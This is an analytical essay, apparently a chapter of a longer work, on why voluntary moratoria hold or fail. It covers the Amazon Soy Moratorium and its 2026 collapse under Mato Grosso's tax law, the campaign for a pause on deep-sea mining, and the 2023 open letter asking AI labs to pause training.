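In July 2006 the companies that bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon promised to stop buying soy grown on newly cleared forest land. No law required this, and unlike the driftnet fleets, the companies did not face an import ban if they refused. The promise, known as the Amazon Soy Moratorium, lasted more than nineteen years and probably saved a lot of forest. Most of the companies abandoned it in January 2026, days after a Brazilian state began withdrawing tax benefits from any company that kept it.

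### The campaign and the promise

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report that linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the clearing of millions of hectares of forest, and called on them to leave the Amazon. Threats of a boycott followed. Two months after the report, the Brazilian Association of Vegetable Oil Industries (Abiove) and the National Association of Grain Exporters announced a two-year ban on buying soy from land cleared after 24 July 2006 (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020, *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*). Their members renewed the ban every year or two until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely. They also moved the cut-off date to 22 July 2008, to match one in Brazil's revised Forest Code. This exempted land cleared in the two years between the old date and the new one.

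The promise cost the traders little. Farmers had already cleared between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of land suitable for soy before the cut-off date, mostly for cattle, and the traders could buy any soy grown there. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the Amazon's soy area more than tripled under the moratorium and that the signatories expanded their business in the region. Nearly all the big buyers had joined, so a trader that turned down a farmer's soy had little reason to fear that a competitor would buy it. In the first section's terms, the traders gave up little profit and lost little to rivals, while the threat from customers was large.

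A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies ran the monitoring. Each year it commissioned satellite maps of soy fields in every municipality with more than 5,000 hectares of soy. Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that these municipalities contained 98% of the Amazon's soy area in 2018/19. The group compared the maps with the government's deforestation data to find soy on clearings of more than 25 hectares made after the cut-off date. It then used the national land registry, and sometimes a visit, to identify each farm, and added the farm to a list of violators. Traders had to check the list before buying, and independent auditors reviewed their suppliers every year.

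By 2018 the group had found 64,316 hectares of soy that broke the rule, or 1.4% of all the soy grown in the Amazon. So compliance was high, but farmers might have stopped clearing forest for soy even without the moratorium.

### How much forest it saved

Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, compared where soy expanded before and after the moratorium. In the two years before it, nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014, only about 1% did. In the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, which the moratorium did not cover, 11% to 23% of each year's new soy fields still replaced native vegetation from 2007 to 2013.

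The moratorium may not explain all of this change, because the government was also cracking down on deforestation in those years. It created reserves, raised penalties and cut off farm credit to offenders. Yearly deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 84% between 2004 and 2012, and the fall began two years before the traders made their pledge. Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur* (2026) reports another popular figure, a 69% fall in deforestation between 2009 and 2022 in the municipalities that the moratorium monitored. That figure has the same problem, because it doesn't separate the moratorium's effect from other causes.

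Heilmayr and colleagues separated the moratorium's effect from that of government enforcement by comparing places where the moratorium applied with places where it did not. The government's main plan against deforestation covered the Legal Amazon, an administrative area that includes part of the Cerrado. The moratorium covered only the Amazon biome, whose boundary follows the vegetation and cuts through states and municipalities. If government enforcement alone had caused the decline, deforestation should have fallen about equally on both sides of that boundary.

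On land suitable for soy, the share of forest lost each year fell from 3.2% to 1.1% in the Amazon and from 2.7% to about 1.3% in the Cerrado part of the Legal Amazon, so the Amazon's rate fell by about 0.7 percentage points more. But officials may have policed the rainforest more strictly than the savanna, so Heilmayr and colleagues repeated the comparison on land where soy grows badly. Stricter policing should have reduced clearing there too, whereas the moratorium should have had little effect. On that land, the Amazon's rate fell by only 0.13 percentage points more than the Cerrado's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

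A model that combines both comparisons and adjusts for other differences between the places estimates that the moratorium reduced yearly deforestation on soy-suitable land by 0.66 (± 0.32) percentage points. That means 35% (± 16) less deforestation than without it, or 18,000 (± 9,000) square kilometres of forest saved by 2016. The central estimate is an area a little smaller than Wales, but only a quarter of the total fall in deforestation on such land, so most of the fall had other causes.

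The estimate would be wrong if something else had discouraged clearing after 2006 only in those parts of the Amazon where soy grows well. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign of this, and trends in the places they compared had been similar before 2006. The promise also had no measurable effect where the working group did not monitor the land and owners had not registered it. Where both had happened, deforestation fell by 1.5 points. Part of that gap may exist because the group monitored the places with the most soy, where a buying ban would matter most anyway. But the gap suggests that farmers responded to the risk of getting caught rather than to the announcement.

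Several of the same researchers worked on all these studies, so independent confirmation would be useful. At Brazil's Supreme Court in April 2026, the soy farmers' association Aprosoja backed a study claiming that the moratorium had not reduced deforestation at all. Academics and environmentalists disputed it, according to *estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (Barros, 2026).

### Where the clearing could have moved

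A ban on one crop in one region can easily shift deforestation to other uses or places, a problem known as leakage. New soy fields mostly replaced pasture, and a rancher who sold his pasture to a soy farmer could use the money to clear forest elsewhere. But the moratorium also made newly cleared pasture worth less, because nobody could later sell soy grown on it. Heilmayr and colleagues found no increase in clearing for purposes other than soy in the Amazon after 2006, and possibly a slight decrease.

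The moratorium applied only to the field where the soy grew, so a farmer could also clear forest for cattle or other crops and keep selling soy from an old field. Gibbs and colleagues counted at least 627 soy farms in Mato Grosso that had illegally cleared forest during the moratorium, while the traders had excluded only 115 farms for violating it. But the moratorium doesn't seem to have led farmers to clear more forest for other uses. Compared with soy farms in the Cerrado, those in the Amazon did not increase such clearing, and their total clearing fell.

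The evidence on the Cerrado is more mixed. Heilmayr and colleagues found no extra deforestation on the Cerrado side of the whole boundary after 2006, but they did find some when they looked only at Mato Grosso, the biggest soy state, as an earlier study had. To check whether soy farmers had moved deeper into the Cerrado, they compared land suitable for soy with other land in several parts of it, and found no significant increase in clearing of the soy land in any of them. But displaced farmers could have gone to any of these places, so none made a clean comparison, and the study could not rule out that clearing had moved farther away, such as to other countries. Rausch and colleagues accept that some of the pressure may have shifted to the Cerrado.

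Doug Morton, a NASA scientist who worked on the 2015 study, said that forest losses in the Cerrado partly offset the gains in the Amazon, according to NASA. But farmers would have cleared much of that land anyway, and only the extra clearing caused by the moratorium counts as leakage. The estimate of 18,000 square kilometres covers only the Amazon, and the area saved worldwide was probably smaller.

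### The farmers' objection

Brazilian law allows landowners in the Amazon to clear up to 20% of their land, but the moratorium made no exception for legal clearing. A farmer who had followed the law could therefore lose access to nearly every large buyer because of a rule that foreign campaigners and multinational companies had agreed among themselves.

Farm groups also called the moratorium a cartel. Competition law generally forbids rival companies to decide together whom they will buy from, which is roughly what the signatories did. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, accused 30 exporters of forming a cartel and called the pact "private self-regulation without legal provision", according to All About Feed's *Brazil soy pact overturned*. Any rivals that agree to limit their activities together, including AI developers, could face a similar complaint.

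The traders replied that the pact was a lawful environmental standard, and Abiove went to court to defend it. The traders also had commercial reasons for it, since customers abroad wanted deforestation-free soy and one shared monitoring system was cheaper than a separate one for each company. Rausch and colleagues compared soy markets under the moratorium with nearby markets outside it and found no systematic difference in the prices farmers received. This is good evidence against price-fixing but weaker evidence against the farmers' actual complaint, because a few hundred excluded farms could lose most of their buyers without affecting the average price.

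The moratorium restricted most soy farmers only slightly. Rausch and colleagues estimate that existing soy farms in the Amazon could legally clear only about 60,000 more hectares of forest, equal to less than 1% of the region's soy area. The same farms could expand soy by nearly 20% on land that was already eligible. But landowners as a whole hold 9.1 million hectares of forest that is suitable for soy and legal to clear, and the moratorium made that land less valuable. Rausch and colleagues therefore suspect that the opposition came at least partly from people who wanted to open up new land. They are not neutral, since they included Greenpeace and WWF staff and both groups' Brazilian branches were defending the moratorium in court, but the land figures support their suspicion.

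### The tax law and the cartel case

In 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law that denied tax incentives and public land to companies whose private agreements set stricter limits than Brazilian law. Gibbs and colleagues had put the state's share of the Amazon's soy at 85%, so no large trader could avoid the law by buying elsewhere. According to STF's *ADI 7774* (2025), the political parties that challenged the law said it also applied to a company's own buying policies. If so, a company could lose these benefits even for a promise it made alone.

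Flávio Dino, the Supreme Court judge in charge of the challenge, suspended the law on 26 December 2024. According to his colleague Toffoli in *ADI 7774*, one of Dino's reasons was that the state seemed to be using taxes as a punishment. On 28 April 2025 Dino partly changed his mind and allowed the tax clause to take effect on 1 January 2026, which gave the traders eight months to prepare.

The separate cartel case began with a complaint from the agriculture committee of Brazil's Congress. The Dairy Site's *Brazil judge blocks suspension of Amazon soy pact* reported that in August 2025 CADE's investigators gave the traders ten days to suspend the moratorium or face fines, partly because the companies were sharing commercially sensitive information. A federal judge blocked the order a week later as "disproportionate and premature", according to AFP's *Brazil court restores Amazon-protecting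 soy moratorium* (2025). On 30 September CADE's tribunal upheld the order but voted four to two to postpone it until 1 January 2026, the day the tax clause was due to take effect.

In November Dino froze every case about the moratorium's legality, including CADE's cartel case. He said he wanted to curb excessive litigation while the Supreme Court was still deciding, according to *STF retoma julgamento de decisão que suspendeu processos sobre moratória da soja* (2026). So the tax clause took effect in January while the cartel case was on hold.

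### The traders leave

On 5 January 2026 Abiove announced that it was withdrawing from the moratorium. Its members include Cargill, Bunge, ADM, Louis Dreyfus, China's Cofco and Brazil's Amaggi. Abiove said the pact had "fulfilled its historical role", according to Bloomberg's *Top Soy Traders Exit Pact That Protects Amazon Forests* (2026). WWF Brazil replied that no law had abolished the pact and that the companies had chosen to put their tax incentives first.

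Estimates of what those incentives were worth differ widely. The president of Mato Grosso's soy farmers' association, citing state estimates, told the Associated Press that signatories received about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year. Veja's *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* reported that a preliminary state audit found at least 4.7 billion reais from 2019 to 2024, or about 0.8 billion a year, with 1.56 billion of the total going to Bunge. The farmers' association had an interest in a high figure and the audit may have missed some benefits, but even the lower figure is a lot of money for the traders to give up over soy they could mostly do without.

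The tax law almost certainly ended the moratorium. Veja reports that the companies began preparing their exit in late 2025 to keep their tax incentives. The cartel case may also have made them more willing to leave by making them worry about fines.

No participant formally declared the moratorium over. Rausch and colleagues write that "most" traders left, so a few presumably stayed. But André Lima, the environment ministry's secretary for deforestation control, compared the pact to a marriage with only one spouse and regarded it as finished.

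The Supreme Court sent the dispute to mediation in March and, after mediation failed, ruled on 12 August 2026. It upheld Mato Grosso's law and a similar one from Rondônia, with only the court's president, Edson Fachin, objecting. A smaller majority also declared the moratorium constitutional and ended the cases against it at CADE and in the courts, according to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*. Dias Toffoli, one of three judges who disagreed on that point, said he considered the moratorium a cartel but thought CADE should decide.

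The traders won the cartel case after they had left the moratorium. They may now legally revive it, but the states may charge them for it. The ruling therefore gave them little reason to return. *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the pact as abandoned at the end of November.

### The forest since January 2026

Traders are still forbidden to buy soy from illegally cleared land, and most of those that left the moratorium say they will keep reducing deforestation through their own policies. Separate policies are likely to work less well than a shared rule, because traders can sell soy from old fields to customers who care about forests and soy from new clearings to customers who don't, which makes clearing forest profitable again. Prosecutors run the Green Grains Protocol, which checks whether soy is legal, but so far it covers only the state of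 Pará and does nothing about legal clearing.

Rausch and colleagues predict that the end of the moratorium will cause another 1.4 million hectares (± 0.67 million) of deforestation over ten years, about 17% of what the Brazilian Amazon lost in the past decade. They assume that the benefit measured in the moratorium's first decade will now be lost, which is reasonable but untested. DW reports that Eduardo Vanin, a soy analyst at the financial firm Marex, expects the soy area in Mato Grosso state to expand by 150,000 hectares and does not foresee a dramatic rise in deforestation.

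It is too early to tell from deforestation figures what effect the traders' exit has had. Deforestation in the Amazon fell to its lowest level in a decade in 2025, when the moratorium was still in force, and Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon*, was still reporting decade-low levels in August 2026. But these totals include clearing for cattle and other purposes, and a farmer who cleared forest after the traders left would hardly have had time to harvest soy from it. The federal government also aims to end deforestation by 2030, and its enforcement could hide the effect of the traders' exit for as long as it lasts.

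### Why it lasted and why it ended

The moratorium survived several changes of government, including Jair Bolsonaro's presidency from 2019 to 2022, when members of his government joined the farmers in attacking it. The traders kept their promise until a state government made it much more expensive to keep, rather than abandoning it one by one because cheating was profitable.

By 2026 the traders were under more pressure to break their promise than to keep it. In 2006 the main threat had come from customers abroad, and the traders' opponents in Brazil could do little except complain. Those opponents had since won over the government of Mato Grosso, the state that grew most of the soy. The foreign customers, unlike the farmers, had no vote there, but they could have threatened to stop buying. Either they did not, or the threat was too weak to outweigh the tax benefits.

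The features that made the moratorium effective also made it easier to attack. Nearly all the buyers had joined, so farmers could not avoid it by selling to someone else, but such wide membership also gave some force to the complaint that it was a cartel. Membership was public, so the state could easily tell which companies to penalise. The traders had joined through their association, so they could also leave through it, and no single company had to go first and take all the blame.

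A binding law might have held up better, as the American statute on driftnets has, but in Brazil that is far from certain. Rausch and colleagues point out that Brazil's Congress recently dismantled the country's environmental licensing system, so a legal ban on clearing could also have been repealed. Pressure from abroad may yet counter such rollbacks. In June 2026 the United States cited the Mato Grosso law in justifying a 25% tariff on Brazil, although the tariff falls on Brazilian exporters in general, not on the state that passed the law.

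Landowners would also have less reason to believe in a replacement. Much of the moratorium's effect came from their belief that large traders would never buy soy grown on newly cleared land. Those who legally cleared forest after 2008 couldn't sell soy from that land to the traders for years, but the traders' exit opened the market to about 739,000 hectares of it. Landowners who hear of a new cut-off date can now reasonably guess that it will last only until the traders find it too expensive, and that clearing the forest and waiting may be profitable.

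## The call for a pause on deep-sea mining

By late 2026, 46 governments had called for a moratorium or "precautionary pause" on mining the deep seabed in international waters. Most supporters of the pause have given up nothing yet, because nobody has ever mined the deep seabed commercially. The soy traders, by contrast, turned away a crop that farmers were already growing. The call for a pause is not the main reason mining has not started, and the United States may permit the first mine in 2027.

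### The nodules and the companies

Mining companies mostly want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie on the seabed four to six kilometres down and contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Their main target is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. To mine the nodules, a company would drive a collecting vehicle across the seabed, pump them up a pipe to a ship, and return the leftover water and mud to the sea.

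The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, agreed in 1982, created the International Seabed Authority to manage the international seabed and protect its wildlife. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the Authority has 172 members and has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, one of which the holder renounced. Seventeen of the contracts cover 1.23 million square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. They allow surveys and tests but not commercial mining, for which the Authority still has no rules. A private company needs a member state to sponsor it.

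The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is probably the closest to mining. Its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. It had no revenue in 2023 or 2024 and lost just over $60 million each year, according to *Q3 balance sheet strength positive*, research that the company paid for. It eventually wants to collect 12 million tonnes of wet nodules a year.

The environmental damage is hard to predict. Mining would remove the nodules, which some animals live on and which take millions of years to form, and stir up sediment that could drift well beyond the mine. Tracks from a mining test in 1979 were still visible more than forty years later, although some animals had returned. Biologists haven't named most of the species in the zone, so they can't say how many live only there. Supporters of mining argue that it would do less harm than mining on land. Much of the world's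 nickel comes from cleared rainforest in Indonesia, so they may be right, but only if seabed metal replaces that nickel instead of adding to it.

### Governments, buyers and banks

Palau launched an alliance of states calling for a moratorium in June 2022, according to Scoop's *World Leaders Call For Urgent Action To Halt The Emerging Deep-Sea Mining*. By October 2025, 37 governments supported the call, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Deep-Sea Mining Could Complicate Fishing and Other Marine Activities* (2025). Kenya, Malawi and Madagascar became the first African supporters in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Africa Must Act Before Deep-Sea Mining Becomes a New Battleground*. Mauritius and Mozambique were among those that followed in July, according to Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau*. Other supporters include Mexico, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada and Chile.

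Most supporters of a pause want it to last until scientists understand the effects of mining and the International Seabed Authority has adequate rules. They haven't agreed how much understanding would be enough. Some of the evidence can come only from fairly large-scale mining, so a pause on these terms could last indefinitely.

The 46 governments are about a quarter of the Authority's members, and few would lose much from a pause. Malawi, for example, is landlocked and has no exploration contract. France, Germany and the UK hold or sponsor exploration contracts, so they would be giving up an option to mine, though they have kept the contracts. Nauru and Tonga, which expect payments from mining, have not joined the call. Neither has China, which sponsors more contracts than any other country.

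In March 2021 BMW, Volvo, Google and the battery maker Samsung SDI pledged not to buy seabed metals or finance seabed mining until the risks were better understood. Volkswagen, Renault and Rivian later joined them. The pledges cost these companies nothing today because nobody is selling seabed metals, and will become expensive only if those metals are cheaper than metals from land.

Even if every signatory keeps its word, a miner will have other customers. Steelmakers use most of the world's nickel and nearly all its manganese, and the electric-car makers' pledges don't bind them. Smelters can also mix metals from different sources, which would make it hard for a carmaker to check that it is keeping its pledge. No outside inspector monitors these pledges, and the same is true of the no-go commitments at World Heritage sites.

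Several banks, including Lloyds, NatWest and the European Investment Bank, refuse to finance deep-sea mining, and the reinsurers Swiss Re and Hannover Re have also excluded it. They forgo little in fees because the industry is so small. Their refusals may still matter more than the manufacturers' pledges, because a mining company needs money and insurance years before it needs customers. How much they matter is unclear, since even a bank with no policy on deep-sea mining would be wary of a company with no revenue, no permit and an untested business.

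### Why the Authority has not allowed mining

The Authority's voting rules give supporters of a pause much more power over the mining rules than over an individual mine. Its 36-member Council must adopt the mining rules by consensus, so a few governments can delay them. But if the Authority's expert commission recommends a company's mining plan, the plan passes unless two-thirds of the Council vote against it, including a majority in each of the Council's groups of states. The 46 governments could not be sure of reaching that threshold.

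In 2021, Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council of the International Seabed Authority two years to finish its mining rules. After that, the Council would have to consider any application even without them. The deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules unfinished. The Council said that nobody should mine commercially until they were in place, but it did not adopt a moratorium. Companies could still apply to the Authority for permission to mine, but none has done so.

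The Authority's session of July 2026 also ended without mining rules. In March the Deep Sea Coalition (2026), an alliance of campaigners, had said adoption was far off, citing a list of 32 outstanding matters. The coalition wanted delay, so its estimate was not neutral, but it was right about the July session. Governments that oppose a moratorium also disagree about environmental standards and how to share the proceeds, so supporters of a pause were not the only cause of the delay.

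### The Metals Company turns to the United States

The United States never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention and is not a member of the Authority. In 1980 Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, a temporary law that allowed American companies to mine the international seabed while the treaty talks continued. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the law, issued four exploration licences in 1984. The defence company Lockheed Martin still holds two of them, but nobody has mined under the law.

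In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining, partly to counter China's influence over the minerals. The Metals Company's new American subsidiary applied to NOAA within days. In January 2026 NOAA began accepting joint applications for exploration and mining, and the company filed one the next day. The new application enlarged its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Parts of that area are covered by exploration contracts that the company's Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries hold with the Authority.

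NOAA first certifies an application, which means it accepts the company's finances, technology and plans as adequate. It then reviews the environmental effects before deciding whether to issue a licence or permit. The company has two main applications.

| | USA-A | USA-B |
|---|---|---|
| What it would allow | exploration and mining | exploration only |
| Area | about 65,000 km² | about 122,000 km² |
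| Certification | decision due by mid-December 2026 | May 2026 |
| Environmental review | still to come | under way since August 2026 |

Conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September 2026 over the USA-B certification. They argue that the agency withheld studies and other documents the public needed to judge the application (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Even if they win, the court may simply order NOAA to redo the certification properly.

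The certification of USA-A has slipped from the end of October to mid-December because NOAA needed time to read more than 1,600 public comments. The Metals Company had expected to finish the process by the first quarter of 2027, but its *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Gerard Barron, as saying that it could have the permit within a year. That is consistent with *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, in which Amanda van Dyke, an industry commentator, reports that at an industry conference in Japan, senior NOAA official Erik Noble promised the first mining permit within twelve months.

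The company also needs money. At the end of September it had about $123 million in cash and credit, enough for about a year and a half if it keeps using $19.4 million a quarter. But it plans to start testing its mining system at sea in late 2027, which will presumably cost more. It has simplified the system to make it cheaper and is asking American agencies to help pay for a processing plant in Texas.

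Its share price has varied widely, ranging from $0.70 to $11.40 in the year to November 2025, which included Trump's order. It was $6.05 in early June 2026, according to Edison Investment Research's *NOAA certifies USA B exploration licence application* (2026). MarketBeat's *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Stock Price Up 13.1%* reported that a director bought shares at $1.61 in late November and that the price was about $2.33 on 1 December.

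### How the Authority and its members responded

The American government maintains that mining the international seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, so long as miners show reasonable regard for other states. The Authority, the European Commission and Chinese authorities dispute this. The United States never joined the treaty that gives the Authority control of the seabed, so the argument is about whether that control has become customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

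In July 2025 the Authority's Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, according to Greenpeace's *Inquiry on Potential Breaches by ISA Contractors* (2026). Seeking American permission for an area held from the Authority is an obvious candidate for a breach. Investigations were still under way a year later, when the Council extended the exploration contract of The Metals Company's Nauru subsidiary. Greenpeace called the extension a reward for contempt of international law, according to Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace*. The extension lets the company return to the Authority if it fails to get American permission.

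The Authority's Assembly, which includes all members, was also due to consider asking an international tribunal for an opinion on mining by non-members, according to Global Times' *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race* (2026). It apparently did not agree to ask for one. WWF said the Assembly's only major decision, apart from the budget, was to give mining companies provisional observer status.

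Because China has its own contracts, it has good reason to defend the Authority's right to decide who mines, whether or not it wants mining to begin soon. Its objections to the American route therefore do not amount to support for a pause.

### Norway postpones its own mining

A coastal state controls the seabed near its own shores and can allow mining there without asking the Authority. Norway's parliament voted in January 2024 to open an area of Arctic seabed larger than the UK. That December the minority Labour and Centre government dropped the first licensing round, planned for 2025, to secure the Socialist Left Party's support for the budget. Another budget deal a year later put off licensing until at least 2029.

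Scientists, campaigners and the European Parliament had asked Norway not to go ahead with deep-sea mining, but the government stopped licensing because it needed the votes of small left-wing parties. It gave up little by stopping, because no company was ready to mine and Norway already earned a great deal from oil and gas. Norway has not joined the 46 governments calling for a pause, and a different parliament could start licensing again.

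The delay was harder on the companies. Loke Marine Minerals, which had hoped for a Norwegian licence, went bankrupt in April 2025, four months after the first postponement. Another Norwegian company, Adepth Minerals, attended an American seabed auction in November 2026 but did not bid. A firm that can't get a licence at home may look for one abroad, although Adepth might have attended the auction even without the delay.

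Greenland may soon follow Norway. In October 2026 its parliament told the government to draft a law suspending seabed mining until at least the end of 2029, according to UA.News' *Greenland Parliament approves drafting law for pause in seabed mining* (2026). All 17 members who took part voted for it. Fishing provides more than 90% of Greenland's exports, so, as in Belize, the people whom damage from mining would hurt have a lot of influence over the decision.

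### What has held mining back

The missing rules are the most immediate obstacle to mining in international waters, and the calls for a pause have made consensus on rules harder to reach. But even with rules in place, there would probably be no mine by now. The best evidence comes from national waters, where the Authority's rules don't apply. Papua New Guinea granted Nautilus Minerals a mining lease in 2011. The company had its seabed machines built but ran out of money and went bankrupt in 2019 without mining anything. The country's government lost about $120 million. No company has yet mined the deep seabed on a commercial scale anywhere.

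Falling metal prices have made deep-sea mining less attractive. Nickel and cobalt prices both fell by more than half between their 2022 peaks and early 2025, while many battery makers switched to a design that uses neither metal. The technology is also unfinished. In a 2022 trial, The Metals Company and its partner Allseas, an offshore contractor, lifted about 3,000 tonnes of nodules, far below the millions of tonnes a year that they want to produce.

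These obstacles are hard to separate, because investors hesitate to pay for ships and machines that may never be allowed to mine. The rise in The Metals Company's shares in 2025 suggests that permission matters a lot to investors. But the shares lost almost three quarters of their value between June and late November 2026, while NOAA was still moving towards a permit. The slower timetable may explain some of the fall, but investors probably also doubted that the company could raise enough money or mine at a profit.

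The American auction on 19 November adds a little evidence. The government offered 127,500 square kilometres of seabed off American Samoa, although the territory's governor objected, and set royalties at only 2% for the first five years of production. Van Dyke reports in *American Samoa, Wetstone, and the Beginning of a Brand New Industry* (2026) that only one company bid, at the minimum price, and won the whole area for $6 million. She also writes that the nodules there look less valuable than those in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, so a better site might still attract higher bids.

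The Metals Company's attempt to mine under an American permit will test these explanations. If it gets the permit and soon starts mining at a profit, the missing rules were probably the main obstacle. If it gets the permit and still can't raise the money or make the mining system work, the halt credited to the pause would have happened anyway.

### What one willing government can do

Until April 2025, companies that wanted to mine the international seabed mostly dealt with the Authority, where supporters of a pause could at least delay them. American law had offered another route since 1980, but companies hardly used it until Trump ordered agencies to speed it up. At least seven companies have submitted about a dozen applications since then. The areas they have applied for or already hold under American law total about half the area the Authority has contracted out in the Clarion-Clipperton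 Zone. No other government is known to accept such applications, but a company needs only one, as Ethiopia needed only one willing lender for its dam.

The American route also makes waiting riskier for everyone else. Nodules don't move, so a country that waits normally finds its area untouched. But some of the American applications overlap with areas the Authority has contracted to others or reserved for developing countries. If the United States lets a company mine one of those areas, whoever was waiting loses the nodules, which is the *L* in the first section's inequality. That gives contract holders a reason to ask for permission sooner. In response, some of the Authority's members want to finish the rules quickly. The Deep Sea Coalition calls this giving in to coercion, and wants the Authority's members to use their existing powers to make unilateral mining unviable.

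The United States supplied the threat that made the non-binding request on driftnets effective, but it is now the government offering permits for seabed mining, and the countries that want a pause have no comparable threat to use against it. They may have more influence over the companies. The Metals Company plans to use a ship owned by Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, and may send its first nodules to a smelter in Japan because its Texas plant is unlikely to be ready. Switzerland and Japan are both members of the Authority, and either could try to stop its companies from taking part.

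Japan has exploration contracts and has not joined the call for a pause, so it is unlikely to turn away the business. Switzerland has joined and has so far given up almost nothing by doing so. If it stopped Allseas, the Swiss-based company would lose a contract it has spent years preparing for.

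## Open letters asking AI developers to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, asked AI developers in an open letter to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. No leading developer announced a pause. The institute could only collect signatures, whereas the governments that want a pause on seabed mining can vote in the body that writes the rules for that industry. Campaigners made two broader appeals to governments in 2025. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to slow AI down.

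### What the 2023 letter asked for

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 29 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available, two weeks earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers. If they did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

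Developers could keep selling their existing models and train weaker ones. During the pause, they were to work with outside experts to write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted governments to create AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, and make companies liable for harm.

The open letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Two days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested a limit on the computation used in training and said the request affected only a very small number of developers. It did not explain how anyone would check that those developers had stopped.

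By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, three researchers at Google's DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign.

### What the developers did in the next six months

OpenAI may have done what the letter asked without changing its plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 13 April that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't "for some time", and told the Senate in May that it had no plans to start within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Business Insider quotes him as agreeing with parts of the letter but complaining that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for more than six months after training it. Nobody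 outside the company could check whether GPT-5 was in training.

Google had more to lose from pausing because it was behind. On 10 May it released a new model, PaLM 2, and a Google DeepMind vice president announced that a larger one, Gemini, was "still in training" (Ghahramani, 2023, *Introducing PaLM 2*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Gemini's largest version took about 5.0 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Both figures are rough, but Gemini is the clearest case of a developer doing what the institute had asked everyone not to do.

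| Developer | What it did, April to September 2023 | Training a model above GPT-4's level? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gave ChatGPT the ability to handle images and speech in September | no, according to Altman |
| Google | released PaLM 2 on 10 May and continued training Gemini | almost certainly |
| Anthropic | released Claude 2 on 11 July | not known |
| Meta | released Llama 2 on 18 July and planned a model to match GPT-4 | probably not yet |
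| xAI | announced its existence on 12 July | probably not yet |

Claude 2 and Llama 2 were probably weaker than GPT-4, so the letter would have allowed both. Neither is on Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But investment continued to grow. In September, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Gizmodo (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun.

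A pause at GPT-4's level would therefore have hurt OpenAI little and preserved its lead, while preventing Google from catching up. Google would have lost a lot by stopping (*P* and *L* in the first section), and the letter added little pressure to stop.

### Musk and the organisers afterwards

By mid-April, Musk had reportedly bought about 10,000 of the specialised chips needed to train AI (Engadget, *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*). In June he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023). A month later he announced his own AI company, xAI (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*).

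Musk's conduct may be partly hypocritical, but a person can consistently want everybody to stop while refusing to be the only one who does. His conduct does show that signing was not a promise to stop, even for someone with the money to build a frontier model.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said in a September 2023 interview that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). Organisers of a failed campaign have an obvious reason to say this afterwards. But if he meant it, the letter is a poor test of what a serious attempt to negotiate a pause could have achieved.

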